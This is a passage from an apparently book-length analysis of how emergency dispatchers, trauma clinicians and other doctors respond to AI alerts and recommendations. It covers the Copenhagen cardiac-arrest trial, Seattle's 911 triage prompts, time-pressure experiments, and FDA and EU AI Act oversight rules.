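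ICAO adopted standards for ACAS X in March 2022, according to its paper *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo*, and they took effect that November. A regulation from the European Union (2025) requires large turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa, so in 2026 the new system is optional for airlines there. In April 2025 at least 25,000 aircraft worldwide had TCAS II, but EUROCONTROL could not say when the first aircraft with ACAS Xa would fly in Europe, because some of the system's components still needed approval and manufacturers had not made clear when they would supply it.

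## Cardiac arrest alerts in the dispatch room: correct warnings that changed little

In Copenhagen, an AI system analysed emergency calls and put an alert on the dispatcher's screen when it detected a possible cardiac arrest. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, unlike airline pilots, who have to obey a collision warning. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested the alerts in a randomised trial, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. On calls where the AI had correctly detected an arrest, showing the alert made no clear difference to how often or how quickly dispatchers recognised it.

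### How the trial worked

Someone in cardiac arrest needs chest compressions immediately, and the caller may not realise this until the dispatcher tells them. Copenhagen's emergency medical service covers 1.8 million people and takes about 130,000 emergency calls a year. Its dispatchers are nurses and paramedics with six weeks of training in handling calls and coaching callers through compressions.

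The AI converted speech to text and estimated the chance of an arrest from the words, updating the estimate every second. If the estimate passed a set threshold, an alert appeared prominently on the dispatcher's main screen. The alert gave no reasons, as Hildt (2025) points out in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* The alert itself was descriptive advice, but the trial's protocol required a dispatcher who accepted it to send an ambulance and a doctor-staffed vehicle at once.

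From September 2018 to December 2019, a computer decided at random whether to show or hide the alert on each call that the AI flagged. The researchers later used Denmark's cardiac arrest register to find out which patients had really been in arrest. They excluded the false alarms, along with calls where someone had begun resuscitation before ringing. That left 654 arrests:

| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
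|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 min | 1.70 min |
| Dispatcher began instructions for compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to those instructions | 2.52 min | 2.48 min |

None of these differences was statistically significant (P = .15 for recognition). The AI usually detected the arrest first, after about 1.4 minutes on average. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds later, and those whose alert was hidden recognised it 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared, so seeing the alert apparently saved almost no time.

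If dispatchers had acted on every alert they saw, they would have caught the 22 arrests they missed. They would also have recognised the other 296 about 20 seconds sooner, cutting the average time to recognition by roughly a fifth.

### What the trial could and could not detect

Dispatchers had little room to improve in the trial, because they recognised over 90% of the arrests even without seeing an alert. Across all the calls that the AI processed, they recognised only 77.5% of arrests. The trial left out the arrests that the AI had missed, which were probably harder to recognise. Hildt notes that the dispatchers and the AI missed the same patients, though the AI missed fewer. An aid that misses the same calls as the expert is less useful than one that makes different mistakes.

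Blomberg and colleagues designed the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points. But dispatchers recognised 90.5% of arrests when the alert was hidden, so even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 points. The results are roughly compatible with anything from a two-point loss to a seven-point gain. A seven-point gain would mean catching most of the arrests that dispatchers otherwise missed, so the trial doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit.

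The computer also randomised calls rather than dispatchers, so the same dispatcher could see an alert on one call and not on the next. If dispatchers learned from the alerts to listen for certain phrases, they could have used that knowledge on calls where the alert was hidden, which would have made the two groups of calls look more alike.

The trial also could not show whether dispatchers would miss arrests because the AI had not flagged them. Half of the alerts were hidden, and the AI processed only about 75% of calls because of downtime, so dispatchers had no reason to take the lack of an alert as a sign that there was no arrest. In everyday use they might start to do so, as the students in Skitka's simulator relied on their aid when it gave no prompt. The AI missed 15% of arrests, or about 166 among the calls it processed. A dispatcher who was less vigilant when no alert appeared could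 do worse on those calls than one without the AI.

Dispatchers also faced obstacles to helping these patients after recognising the arrest. Among the calls with visible alerts, they failed to recognise 22 arrests, but they recognised at least 90 others without starting instructions for compressions. Sometimes this was unavoidable, since 17 of the callers in the second group could not reach the patient. A better alert would not solve that problem or any other that arises after recognition.

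### Why four in five alerts were false

The 654 arrests make the AI look better than it was in practice, because the researchers had removed the false alarms. Dispatchers had to work with all the alerts, and most were wrong, mainly because so few calls were cardiac arrests. Of the 169,049 calls the AI processed, only 1,110, or about one in 152, were cardiac arrests of the kind the researchers counted.

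The AI's sensitivity, the share of arrests that it flagged, was 85.0%. Its specificity, the share of other calls that it correctly left alone, was 97.4%. These rates give approximately the following numbers:

| | Cardiac arrest | No cardiac arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI raised an alert | 944 | 4,370 | 5,314 |
| AI raised no alert | 166 | 163,569 | 163,735 |
| Total | 1,110 | 167,939 | 169,049 |

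The positive predictive value is the number of correct alerts divided by all alerts:

944 ÷ (944 + 4,370) = 17.8%

The AI wrongly flagged only 2.6% of the calls that were not arrests, but there were so many of these calls that false alarms outnumbered true ones by more than four to one. If one call in ten had been an arrest, about 78% of the same AI's alerts would have been correct. Someone who knows only the sensitivity and specificity could badly misjudge how far to trust an alert.

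The AI would have had to flag only about 0.6% of calls that weren't cardiac arrests, less than a quarter of its actual rate, for half of its alerts to be correct at the real base rate. Dispatchers wrongly identified an arrest on only about 0.4% of these calls (a specificity of 99.6%), and they were right about 55.8% of the calls they judged to be arrests. A higher alert threshold would also have reduced false alarms, but the AI would have missed more arrests.

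In an earlier test on recorded calls, the AI's sensitivity was 84.1% and its specificity 97.3%, almost the same as in the trial. A decline in accuracy since development therefore does not explain the false alarms. An AI can perform as its designers expect and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alert.

### Whether dispatchers were wrong to ignore the alerts

An alert has an 18% chance of being right on average, but a much lower chance when the dispatcher doubts it. A dispatcher who has been listening to the caller already knows a good deal about the patient and often agrees with the AI, so the decision is harder when they doubt the alert. In the kitchen call at the start, missing an arrest was ten times as bad as giving needless compressions, so the dispatcher should have followed any warning with more than about a 9% chance of being right. The average alert is above that threshold,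 but this doesn't establish that an alert the dispatcher doubts is above it too.

The trial's figures allow a rough estimate of how often the AI was right when it and the dispatcher disagreed. The researchers counted 4,283 false alerts, including those hidden from dispatchers. Dispatchers sent a full cardiac arrest response to most of these patients anyway, but not to 1,519. They also failed to recognise 54 real arrests, 22 with the alert visible and 32 with it hidden. If these 1,573 calls represent the disagreements, the AI was right in about 3.4% of them.

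This is only an approximation, because dispatchers never saw about half of the alerts and may have sent a full response to some of the patients whose arrests they missed. But it shows why ignoring an alert could be more reasonable than a count of only the confirmed arrests suggests. At 3.4%, an alert alone is not enough reason for the dispatcher in the kitchen call to tell the husband to start compressions.

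If dispatchers had complied with every alert, including the hidden ones, they would have made 1,519 more emergency dispatches, a rise of 2.7%. That is about three more a day. They would have recognised one more arrest every nine days, or one for every 28 extra dispatches, and recognised many other arrests earlier. On these figures, dispatchers should have sent the ambulance if missing an arrest was more than 28 times as bad as a needless dispatch.

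It probably was, as long as the service had ambulances to spare. An unneeded ambulance uses some fuel and about an hour of a crew's time, while a patient whose arrest goes unrecognised can die. Sending one is harder to justify on a busy night, when it might have been the nearest ambulance to someone having a stroke. The 2.7% also counts only ambulances, but the full response included a doctor-staffed vehicle, and a service is likely to have fewer of those.

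So it probably makes sense for dispatchers to send help in response to the alert while they ask another question about the patient's breathing. They can turn the ambulance back if the answer is reassuring and have the caller start compressions if it is not. Dispatchers in the trial were already supposed to send help at once if they believed the alert. A stronger rule would have them send it even when they had doubts. They would then need to be sure only before starting compressions or cancelling the ambulance.

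Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers had not complied with the alerts and would need more confidence in the AI. Lack of confidence is one plausible explanation, but Hildt, writing four years later, found that no study had investigated the reasons. She suggests that they may include poor training and communication, a lack of trust, the absence of explanations and the many false alarms. Dispatchers may also have taken the alerts seriously but asked the questions they would have asked anyway. In that case, distrust was less of a problem than the fact that the alerts contained nothing to help them decide sooner whether the patient was in cardiac arrest.

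Explanations might persuade dispatchers to follow alerts more often. In the used-car experiment, a richer display made people follow advice more, whether it was right or wrong. That could still be an improvement for ambulance dispatch, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed arrest. Explanations would be more useful if they also helped dispatchers decide which alerts to believe. For instance, the screen could show that the caller had described the patient as "snoring", so that the dispatcher could ask whether the sound was normal breathing. The explanation would have to be very short, because the dispatcher is also listening to a frightened caller.

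### Seattle: an alert that recommends less help

Seattle's Fire Department uses AI from Corti, the Danish company whose technology was tested in Copenhagen, for nearly the opposite purpose. The AI listens to all medical 911 calls and prompts dispatchers to send some callers to a nurse instead of immediately sending an ambulance. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, reported that the department had been using the prompts since December 2023 without telling callers.

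The department had worked with Corti for years before that. It first let the company test whether its AI could detect cardiac arrests in Seattle's calls, and later used the AI to check finished calls for mistakes. The department says the live prompts concern only the nurse line. American Medical Response, the city's ambulance contractor, runs this line from Texas. The nurses can give advice, arrange a video appointment, send the caller to a clinic by taxi or order an ambulance. In 2022, the city stopped applying its usual time limits to ambulances that the nurses order, and it does not track how long those patients wait.

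In Seattle, unlike Copenhagen, wrongly following the AI is therefore worse than wrongly ignoring it. A Copenhagen dispatcher who follows a false alert sends an unnecessary ambulance to someone who is not in arrest, but a Seattle dispatcher who follows a wrong prompt may leave someone seriously ill waiting hours for one. Suppose that diverting such a patient is ten times as bad as sending an ambulance to someone who could have managed without it. The dispatcher should then follow the prompt only if it is more than about 91% likely to be right, compared with 9% for the cardiac arrest warning in the kitchen call. A dispatcher might therefore sensibly act on doubtful cardiac arrest warnings but reject fairly reliable prompts to divert patients.

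Referrals to the nurse line rose after the prompts began. Corti put the rise at 50% in a 2024 news release, but the department later corrected this to 32%. Corti says the increase was in line with the department's protocols. The extra referrals may have freed ambulances for more urgent calls, but the higher rate does not show whether the additional callers were suitable for the nurse line. Nobody randomised the prompts, so something else may have caused part of the rise.

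Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, had also hoped to make dispatchers more consistent, since some used the nurse line much more than others. He told a symposium in 2025 that the prompts had not changed this, possibly because dispatchers who already liked the nurse line followed them and the others ignored them. Sayre nevertheless said that the work had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it on more serious calls. The published referral figures only weakly support that step, because they do not measure accuracy and a wrong recommendation would do more harm on a serious call.

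The Seattle and Copenhagen results are hard to compare because they measure different things. The Copenhagen study measured how often dispatchers correctly recognised an arrest, whereas the Seattle results so far cover only how often dispatchers took a particular action. The decisions also differed. Recognising an arrest has a correct answer, which dispatchers usually reached without help. Whether a caller with a sore back needs an ambulance is more a matter of judgement, so a prompt had more room to change the decision. Dispatchers may also find it easier to follow advice that names an action, as people did in the crisis-line experiment.

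### The dispute in Seattle

The department has stressed that dispatchers make the final decision and that it does not penalise those who ignore a prompt. This matters because a dispatcher who expected a reprimand for every override would be overseeing the AI in name only. But dispatchers also need to find out when they were wrong. If a patient waits five hours for an ambulance that a nurse ordered, the city has no record of the wait, and the dispatcher may never hear about it. Kahneman and Klein's condition of quick and clear feedback is therefore not met, and much of the evidence needed to judge the AI is missing.

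OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, links the system to a wrongful death lawsuit. The death happened in 2022, more than a year before the prompts began, so it is not evidence about them. A 71-year-old woman waited over ten hours for an ambulance after a dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line, and she died without receiving care, according to her estate. The case shows the harm a wrong referral might do, whether or not an AI suggested it. American Medical Response settled the lawsuit in the summer of 2026.

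City councillors questioned the department in September, as Beekman reported in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*. In May, the department had no figures to share on whether the AI helped patients. By September, officials said that the University of Washington was evaluating it, but they did not immediately give details. Bob Kettle, who chairs the council's public safety committee, wanted the city to track waits for ambulances ordered by the nurses. The fire chief replied that this would need American Medical Response's agreement, because the company had signed a new five-year contract in 2025.

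Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), dated 31 August, covers a trial of a different Corti product, Corti Assistant, which transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. Crews tell patients about the transcription beforehand, and patients can refuse it. People who ring 911 have not been told about the AI that monitors their calls or given the chance to refuse it, although it can affect whether an ambulance comes.

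In November the public learned that a city technology officer had warned the Fire Department about bias in 2019. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) says the officer recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public, and that these "apparently went almost nowhere". EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that the warning covered accents and disabilities as well as race, and that experts want the city to suspend the AI until a public evaluation is complete.

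The concern about accents has some basis in the Copenhagen work, where Hildt notes that the AI had difficulty with callers who had dialects or accents, or who did not speak Danish. Overall accuracy can hide such a problem, as in the earlier example of quiet and noisy calls. A dispatcher who relied on the overall figure would trust the AI too much on the calls where they were also struggling to understand the caller. An evaluation in Seattle would therefore need to report results for different groups of callers and follow what happened to patients after the transfer.

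### How many 911 centres use AI

Seattle was among the first American cities to use AI during live emergency calls, but interest has spread. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. This figure combines centres that rely on AI every day with those still deciding whether to buy it, so it does not show how many dispatchers get advice during emergencies. The survey also questioned 740 individuals, several of whom could have worked at the same centre.

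Respondents wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcribing calls, translating and handling non-emergency lines. They broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff. Two counties near Seattle, Snohomish and Kitsap, have already begun using AI agents to answer non-emergency lines, and Snohomish also has an AI assistant for emergency calls.

Staff shortages are part of AI's appeal to emergency centres. In an earlier survey of 1,379 emergency centre workers, 74% reported unfilled jobs, according to Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*. AI that transcribes and translates could give an overworked dispatcher more time to think about a call, but AI that raises four false alarms for every true one could take some of that time away, a problem hospitals have had with sepsis alarms.

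### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act (2024) classes AI as high-risk if services use it to evaluate emergency calls or to decide who gets help first. Article 14 requires makers to design such AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Under Article 26, an ambulance service that uses high-risk AI must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

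Copenhagen's dispatchers were already free to override the AI, as Article 14 describes, and they did. The Act's warning about over-reliance fits Seattle's prompts better than Copenhagen's alerts, which dispatchers were more likely to rely on too little. But the requirement that people understand the AI's limits could help with both problems. A dispatcher who knows that 18% of alerts are correct, and that catching an arrest is worth sending some ambulances needlessly, has a better basis for acting than one who has only been told that the AI is 97% accurate on calls without an arrest.

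These duties do not apply yet. The EU had planned to enforce them from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed this to 2 December 2027 for this category of AI, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until then, an ambulance service in the EU can introduce AI that triages emergency calls without meeting the Act's requirements for human oversight.

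## Trauma teams: when a recommendation arrives after the decision

In Copenhagen, the AI usually detected a cardiac arrest before the dispatcher did, but in a trauma room the doctor may well decide before the AI's advice arrives. Clinicians often did so in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, an experiment in which Angela Mastrianni and colleagues gave advice to 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other trauma clinicians. The researchers scripted the advice to look like an AI's output, so the results show how clinicians respond to such advice, not how good an AI would be at giving it.

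### Twelve injured children

When a badly injured child reaches a trauma centre, the team leader typically stands at the foot of the bed and listens as the ambulance crew describes what happened and a colleague examining the child calls out the findings. The leader must quickly decide whether the child needs treatments such as a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

Each clinician judged 12 cases online, all based on real children treated at one American hospital. The researchers chose cases in which the need for blood or surgery was borderline according to statistical models. A recorded voice gave the report, which lasted about a minute and a half, while a clock counted down. Clinicians could answer at any point until 30 seconds after the report ended. Two physicians reviewed the records to decide which children had needed blood. For brain surgery, the researchers counted whatever the child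 had received as the correct answer, which assumes the original surgeons were right.

In three cases the clinicians had no aid. In three others, a display summarised the findings as the voice reported them, highlighting anything abnormal and any changing vital signs. In the remaining six, clinicians saw the same kind of summary and then, when the report ended, a recommendation for or against each treatment. Three of these 12 recommendations were wrong. The researchers warned clinicians that the system could make mistakes, but did not tell them how often.

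The summary is descriptive advice and the recommendation is prescriptive, so the fullest display was the combination missing from the icing experiment. One clinician had trouble with the videos, which left 816 decisions by 34 people:

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Summary and recommendation against no aid | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Summary alone against no aid | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
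| Summary and recommendation against summary alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. At that odds ratio, a clinician with a 55% chance of being right without an aid would have about a 69% chance with the full display. Accuracy with the summary alone fell in between, so the experiment does not show that adding recommendations is better than giving only a summary. Neither display detectably changed how long clinicians took.

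### Answers before the examination

Clinicians gave about half of their first answers after hearing the ambulance report and the child's vital signs, but before hearing any examination findings. For transfusion, 44 of the 408 first answers came by the time the voice had described how the injury happened. Clinicians later changed only 11% of their first answers, and most settled on a final answer while the report was still running.

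This resembles the fire officers' recognition-primed decisions, but here the fast judgements were not very accurate. Without an aid, clinicians were right about 56% of the time when they settled on an answer during the report and 55% when they settled on it afterwards, while guessing on a yes-or-no question would have given about 50%. The researchers had picked hard cases, so these figures are a poor guide to trauma doctors' usual accuracy. Still, clinicians did no better when they waited for the whole report.

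With the summary, 65% of late answers were right, compared with 55% of early ones. Perhaps the display helped clinicians put the findings together if they waited. But they chose when to answer, and the cases they waited on may have differed from the rest.

### How much the recommendations can have caused

Because the recommendations appeared only when the report ended, many clinicians never saw them:

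| What the clinician did | Correct recommendation (306 decisions) | Wrong recommendation (102 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved on to the next case before it appeared | 103 | 31 |
| Had the right answer and kept it | 88 | 29 |
| Had the wrong answer and kept it | 51 | 26 |
| Switched to match the recommendation | 15 | 2 |
| Anything else, mostly a first answer given afterwards | 49 | 14 |

When a correct recommendation contradicted a clinician's wrong answer, the clinician switched in 15 of 66 decisions (23%). When a wrong recommendation contradicted a right answer, the clinician switched in 2 of 31 (6%). Clinicians may therefore have been somewhat able to tell good advice from bad, though the numbers are small. Their main error was under-reliance, since they kept 51 wrong answers when the correct one was on the screen.

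These switches are too few to explain the whole improvement. They added 15 correct decisions and removed two, a net gain of 13 in 408, or about three percentage points. The recommendations could also have helped clinicians who had not yet answered. About 45 first answers came after a correct recommendation, and 29 of them were right. Without an aid, 55% of late answers were right. At that rate, about 25 of the 45 would have been right anyway, so the recommendations added perhaps four more correct decisions. Together, the two effects come to about four percentage points, but clinicians were right roughly ten points more often with the full display than with no aid.

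Much of that gap was already there before any recommendation appeared. When clinicians settled on an answer during the report, they were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in the cases with only a summary. The two displays worked the same way up to that point. The difference could be due to chance, or the cases with recommendations could have been easier, although the analysis adjusted for some differences between cases. Clinicians may also have listened more carefully when they expected a recommendation.

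Mastrianni and colleagues also detected no difference in accuracy between decisions with correct recommendations and those with incorrect ones. If clinicians had improved mainly by following the advice, they should have done better when it was right. The full display may well help, but the evidence that its recommendations caused the improvement is weak.

Eighteen of the clinicians said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. One emergency doctor found even a wrong recommendation useful because "it forces me to stop and think". Others worried that overriding the system could cause distrust within the team or count against them in court. A surgical resident thought junior doctors might be more afraid to contradict the system.

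### Too early or too late

A recommendation made at the start of the report would reach nearly every clinician, but it would be based on little more than the ambulance crew's account. By the end of the report, the system has more information, but the clinician may have already decided or stopped looking.

The experiment's rates give a rough estimate of how many errors advice corrects when some of it arrives too late. Suppose clinicians have the wrong answer in 100 decisions. A system that is right 75% of the time gives correct advice in 75 of them. If a third of the clinicians have already moved on, about 50 of these recommendations arrive in time, and at a switching rate of 23% they correct about 11 errors. A more accurate system would not help much, because even perfect advice would correct only about 15.

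Doctors in a real trauma room can't click through to the next patient, so more of them would probably see the advice. A team also needs time to prepare blood, so a late recommendation might still prevent a transfusion the child doesn't need. But a team that has started preparing may find it harder to change its decision than one person at a computer. The experiment tested individuals, so it does not show which effect is stronger.

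Early advice would be less risky if it showed which findings were missing. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest this, though their own summary did not do it. They also suggest estimating how likely a further test is to change the recommendation, how long the test will take and how the patient may change in the meantime. A display might read "transfusion likely, abdomen not yet examined". A doctor who reads this early knows to listen for the abdominal findings, much as the commander at the plastics factory knew what the smoke should do next.

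The clinicians worried less about the summary than about the recommendations, and one expected the summary to be "pretty objective". But a summary can also mislead by stressing the wrong finding or omitting an important one. Doctors may examine it less critically, so its errors could be harder to catch.

### Advice before or after a first judgement

Laboratory experiments have varied the order of advice and judgement more directly. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed people the AI's answer first. Forty-seven online workers predicted whether students would pass a course from ten facts, such as absences and past failures. They practised on 15 students, then judged 36 more with the AI's prediction in view. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. In eight cases the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. The workers rejected these false predictions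 48% of the time with 10 seconds and 67% of the time with 25.

Extra time therefore helped people move away from the AI's answer, although the effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate. The researchers had also told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate, but only 58% of the predictions they saw in the test were right.

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants did spatial reasoning and counting tasks, and gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. They tended to keep their first answers, but followed the AI more often when they had longer to make the final decision.

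Extra time thus made Rastogi's workers follow the AI less and Cao's participants follow it more. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that both groups anchored on whichever answer came first, the AI's in Rastogi's experiment and their own in Cao's, and needed time to move away from it.

Rastogi and colleagues offer a formula that can describe both habits. A rational person would multiply the odds they started with by the strength of the evidence and the strength of the AI's advice. The formula gives each of these an exponent:

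odds of an answer = (starting odds)^γ × (strength of evidence)^α × (strength of the AI's advice)^β

For a rational person, all three exponents are 1. A person with β above 1 gives too much weight to the AI, and one with γ above 1 gives too much to what they already believed. Suppose a doctor has heard the whole report and thinks the odds are 1 to 2 that a child needs blood. An aid that is right 75% of the time then recommends a transfusion. This multiplies the odds by 3, to 1.5, so the doctor should change their mind. If γ is 2, the starting odds shrink to 1/4 and the result is 0.75, so the doctor keeps the first answer. If the starting odds were instead 1 to 4, the doctor should reject the recommendation (1/4 × 3 = 0.75), but with a β of 2 would accept it (1/4 × 9 = 2.25).

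Swaroop and colleagues compared the two orders within one experiment, using their puzzles about sick aliens. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation with the puzzle. Others had to answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The results under time pressure were:

| | Advice first | Own answer first | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 74% | 76% | 51% |
| Time per puzzle | 41 s | 55 s | 44 s |
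| Accepted wrong or second-best advice | 59% | 44% | n/a |

Answering first took 14 seconds longer and did not significantly improve scores, even though participants accepted poor advice less often. Without time pressure, the two orders took about the same time and gave similar scores. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles, participants who tended to over-rely on the AI scored 70% when they answered first and 55% when the advice came first. Other participants scored about the same either way and were faster with the advice first.

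Some findings don't fully support the idea that people stick to whatever came first. When Swaroop's participants answered first, time pressure slightly raised their acceptance of poor advice, from 36% to 44%, whereas the idea predicts that they would keep their own answers. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, both before and after seeing an AI's verdict. A 30-second limit lowered their accuracy. Among those who also saw explanations, people with the limit were worse at using right advice to correct a mistake and at keeping a right answer against wrong advice, though neither difference was statistically clear. Time pressure may sometimes just make people worse at judging advice, whether they answer before or after seeing it.

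None of these participants were experts in the task they performed. The trauma experiment did use experts, but it did not vary when the recommendation appeared, so it cannot show what effect earlier advice would have had. Nobody asked the clinicians for a first judgement, but they formed one anyway, which suggests that asking for one would add little when experts recognise a situation within seconds. Asking would be more useful for people who might otherwise wait for the machine's recommendation, if they have time. Swaroop and colleagues also cite clinical imaging research in which experts may have paid less attention to advice after working out their own answer.

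Asking clinicians for a first judgement also does nothing about an error they share with the machine, because agreement gives them no obvious reason to look again. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), a study of pathology, examines inaccurate AI output that confirms a practitioner's mistake, and warns that time pressure may strengthen this effect. In the trauma experiment, 27 clinicians' answers were already wrong when a wrong recommendation appeared to confirm them, and only one changed.

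### How the FDA treats software for urgent decisions

The time a doctor has to examine advice also affects how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms and certain test results.
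3. It supports a health professional's decision or provides recommendations for it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance, issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from 6 January, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion. The FDA reasons that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The guidance is not legally binding, but it sets out for software makers how the FDA interprets the law.

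The FDA's 2022 guidance treated urgency as a reason for software to fail the third criterion (C&M Health Law, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2022). National Law Review noted that the revised text of 6 January removed most of this language but left one mention, perhaps by oversight. In March, two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), clarified in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency no longer considered urgency under the third criterion but still considered it under the fourth.

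The FDA has relaxed its approach to the third criterion. Software that names a single diagnosis or treatment still fails it, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify for this exception because it fails the fourth criterion. The exception can therefore cover a program that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain, but not one that does so for back pain after an accident. Similarly, it can cover a prediction of future heart trouble, but not a prediction for the next 24 hours.

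A real version of the trauma display would almost certainly count as a medical device. Removing the recommendations would probably not change that, since the team would still use the summary to make an urgent decision. The maker may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it.

The FDA argues that automation bias increases in urgent situations because people lack time to consider other information, and it cites a single 2004 paper for this. Swaroop's experiment supports the claim when advice comes before the decision, since time pressure raised acceptance of poor advice from 41% to 59%. The claim fits late advice less well. The trauma clinicians kept a wrong answer despite good advice far more often than they abandoned a right answer for bad advice.

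There is still a good case for oversight. If a doctor cannot examine the reasoning at the bedside, someone else needs to examine the software beforehand, whether doctors are likely to trust it too much or too little. A chance to review the reasoning also helps only if the doctor takes it, and Skitka's students often did not.

The FDA recommends that developers seeking the exemption provide a plain-language account of how they built and tested their software, and that the software display a warning when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. Before designing their display, Mastrianni and colleagues asked 19 physicians what it should include. Only three wanted details of how the model had been built, and only three wanted its performance. But one surgeon in the later experiment distrusted the AI because there was no way to know how it had been trained, as there is with colleagues. Doctors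 could read about training and accuracy before a shift, which would leave the screen free to show what information the system lacks about the child they are treating.

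## Doctors given wrong AI advice: whether experience protects

In the trauma experiment, clinicians gave up a right answer for a wrong recommendation in only 2 of 31 decisions. Doctors in other experiments were easier to mislead. Some researchers planted errors in the advice, and others used a real AI that made its own mistakes. Experience gave some protection, but even very experienced doctors followed a lot of wrong advice.

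### Planted errors and trained doctors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference sources and could also consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, a large language model. All had taken a 20-hour course on what such models can do and how to check their output. Half received ChatGPT's advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

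Three reviewers, who did not know which advice a doctor had received, marked the answers:

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases. If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the share of correct leading diagnoses in those cases fell by roughly 37 points. Haste is unlikely to be the main reason, because the doctors had more than 12 minutes per case and could look things up.

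The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may reflect good advice that the second group did not get, rather than harm from bad advice. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors who have taken it, but not whether the course helped. The main results also do not separate junior doctors from senior ones.

### Ten seconds to judge a tissue sample

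The pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* came closer to the time pressure of an emergency. Twenty-eight pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. They first did this without AI, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second limit.

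The researchers planted no errors, because the AI made enough of its own. They had trained it on one collection of breast cancer images and then used it on images from three collections. It was very accurate on about half of them and made substantial errors on the rest. Even so, it brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average:

| Average error | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
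| No time limit | 13.6 points | 11.7 points |
| Ten seconds | 15.3 points | 12.2 points |

Some estimates got worse with AI, which the average doesn't show. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that line. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. In another 29, the AI corrected an expert's mistake. An expert's estimate of the same image can vary from one week to the next, so some of these changes might have happened without the AI.

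Harmful changes were equally frequent with and without time pressure, at 19 in each condition, but the estimates involved were further from the truth under time pressure, by an average of 28 points compared with 19 points without it. Experts also relied more on the AI when they had ten seconds, moving about 54% of the way from their own estimate to the AI's, compared with 48% when they had no limit. For example, an expert who would say 20% alone and sees an AI estimate of 60% would end at about 39% without a limit and 42% with one, on the wrong side of the threshold in both cases. Extra reliance may therefore make errors larger without making them more common, though a shift this small would not explain the whole increase. The evidence for larger errors is weaker than the evidence for increased reliance because it rests on those 38 estimates.

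### What experience changes

The clearest comparison of experience levels is an earlier study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which the review *Augmentation or erosion* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The radiologists' accuracy depended heavily on whether the suggestion was right:

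| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
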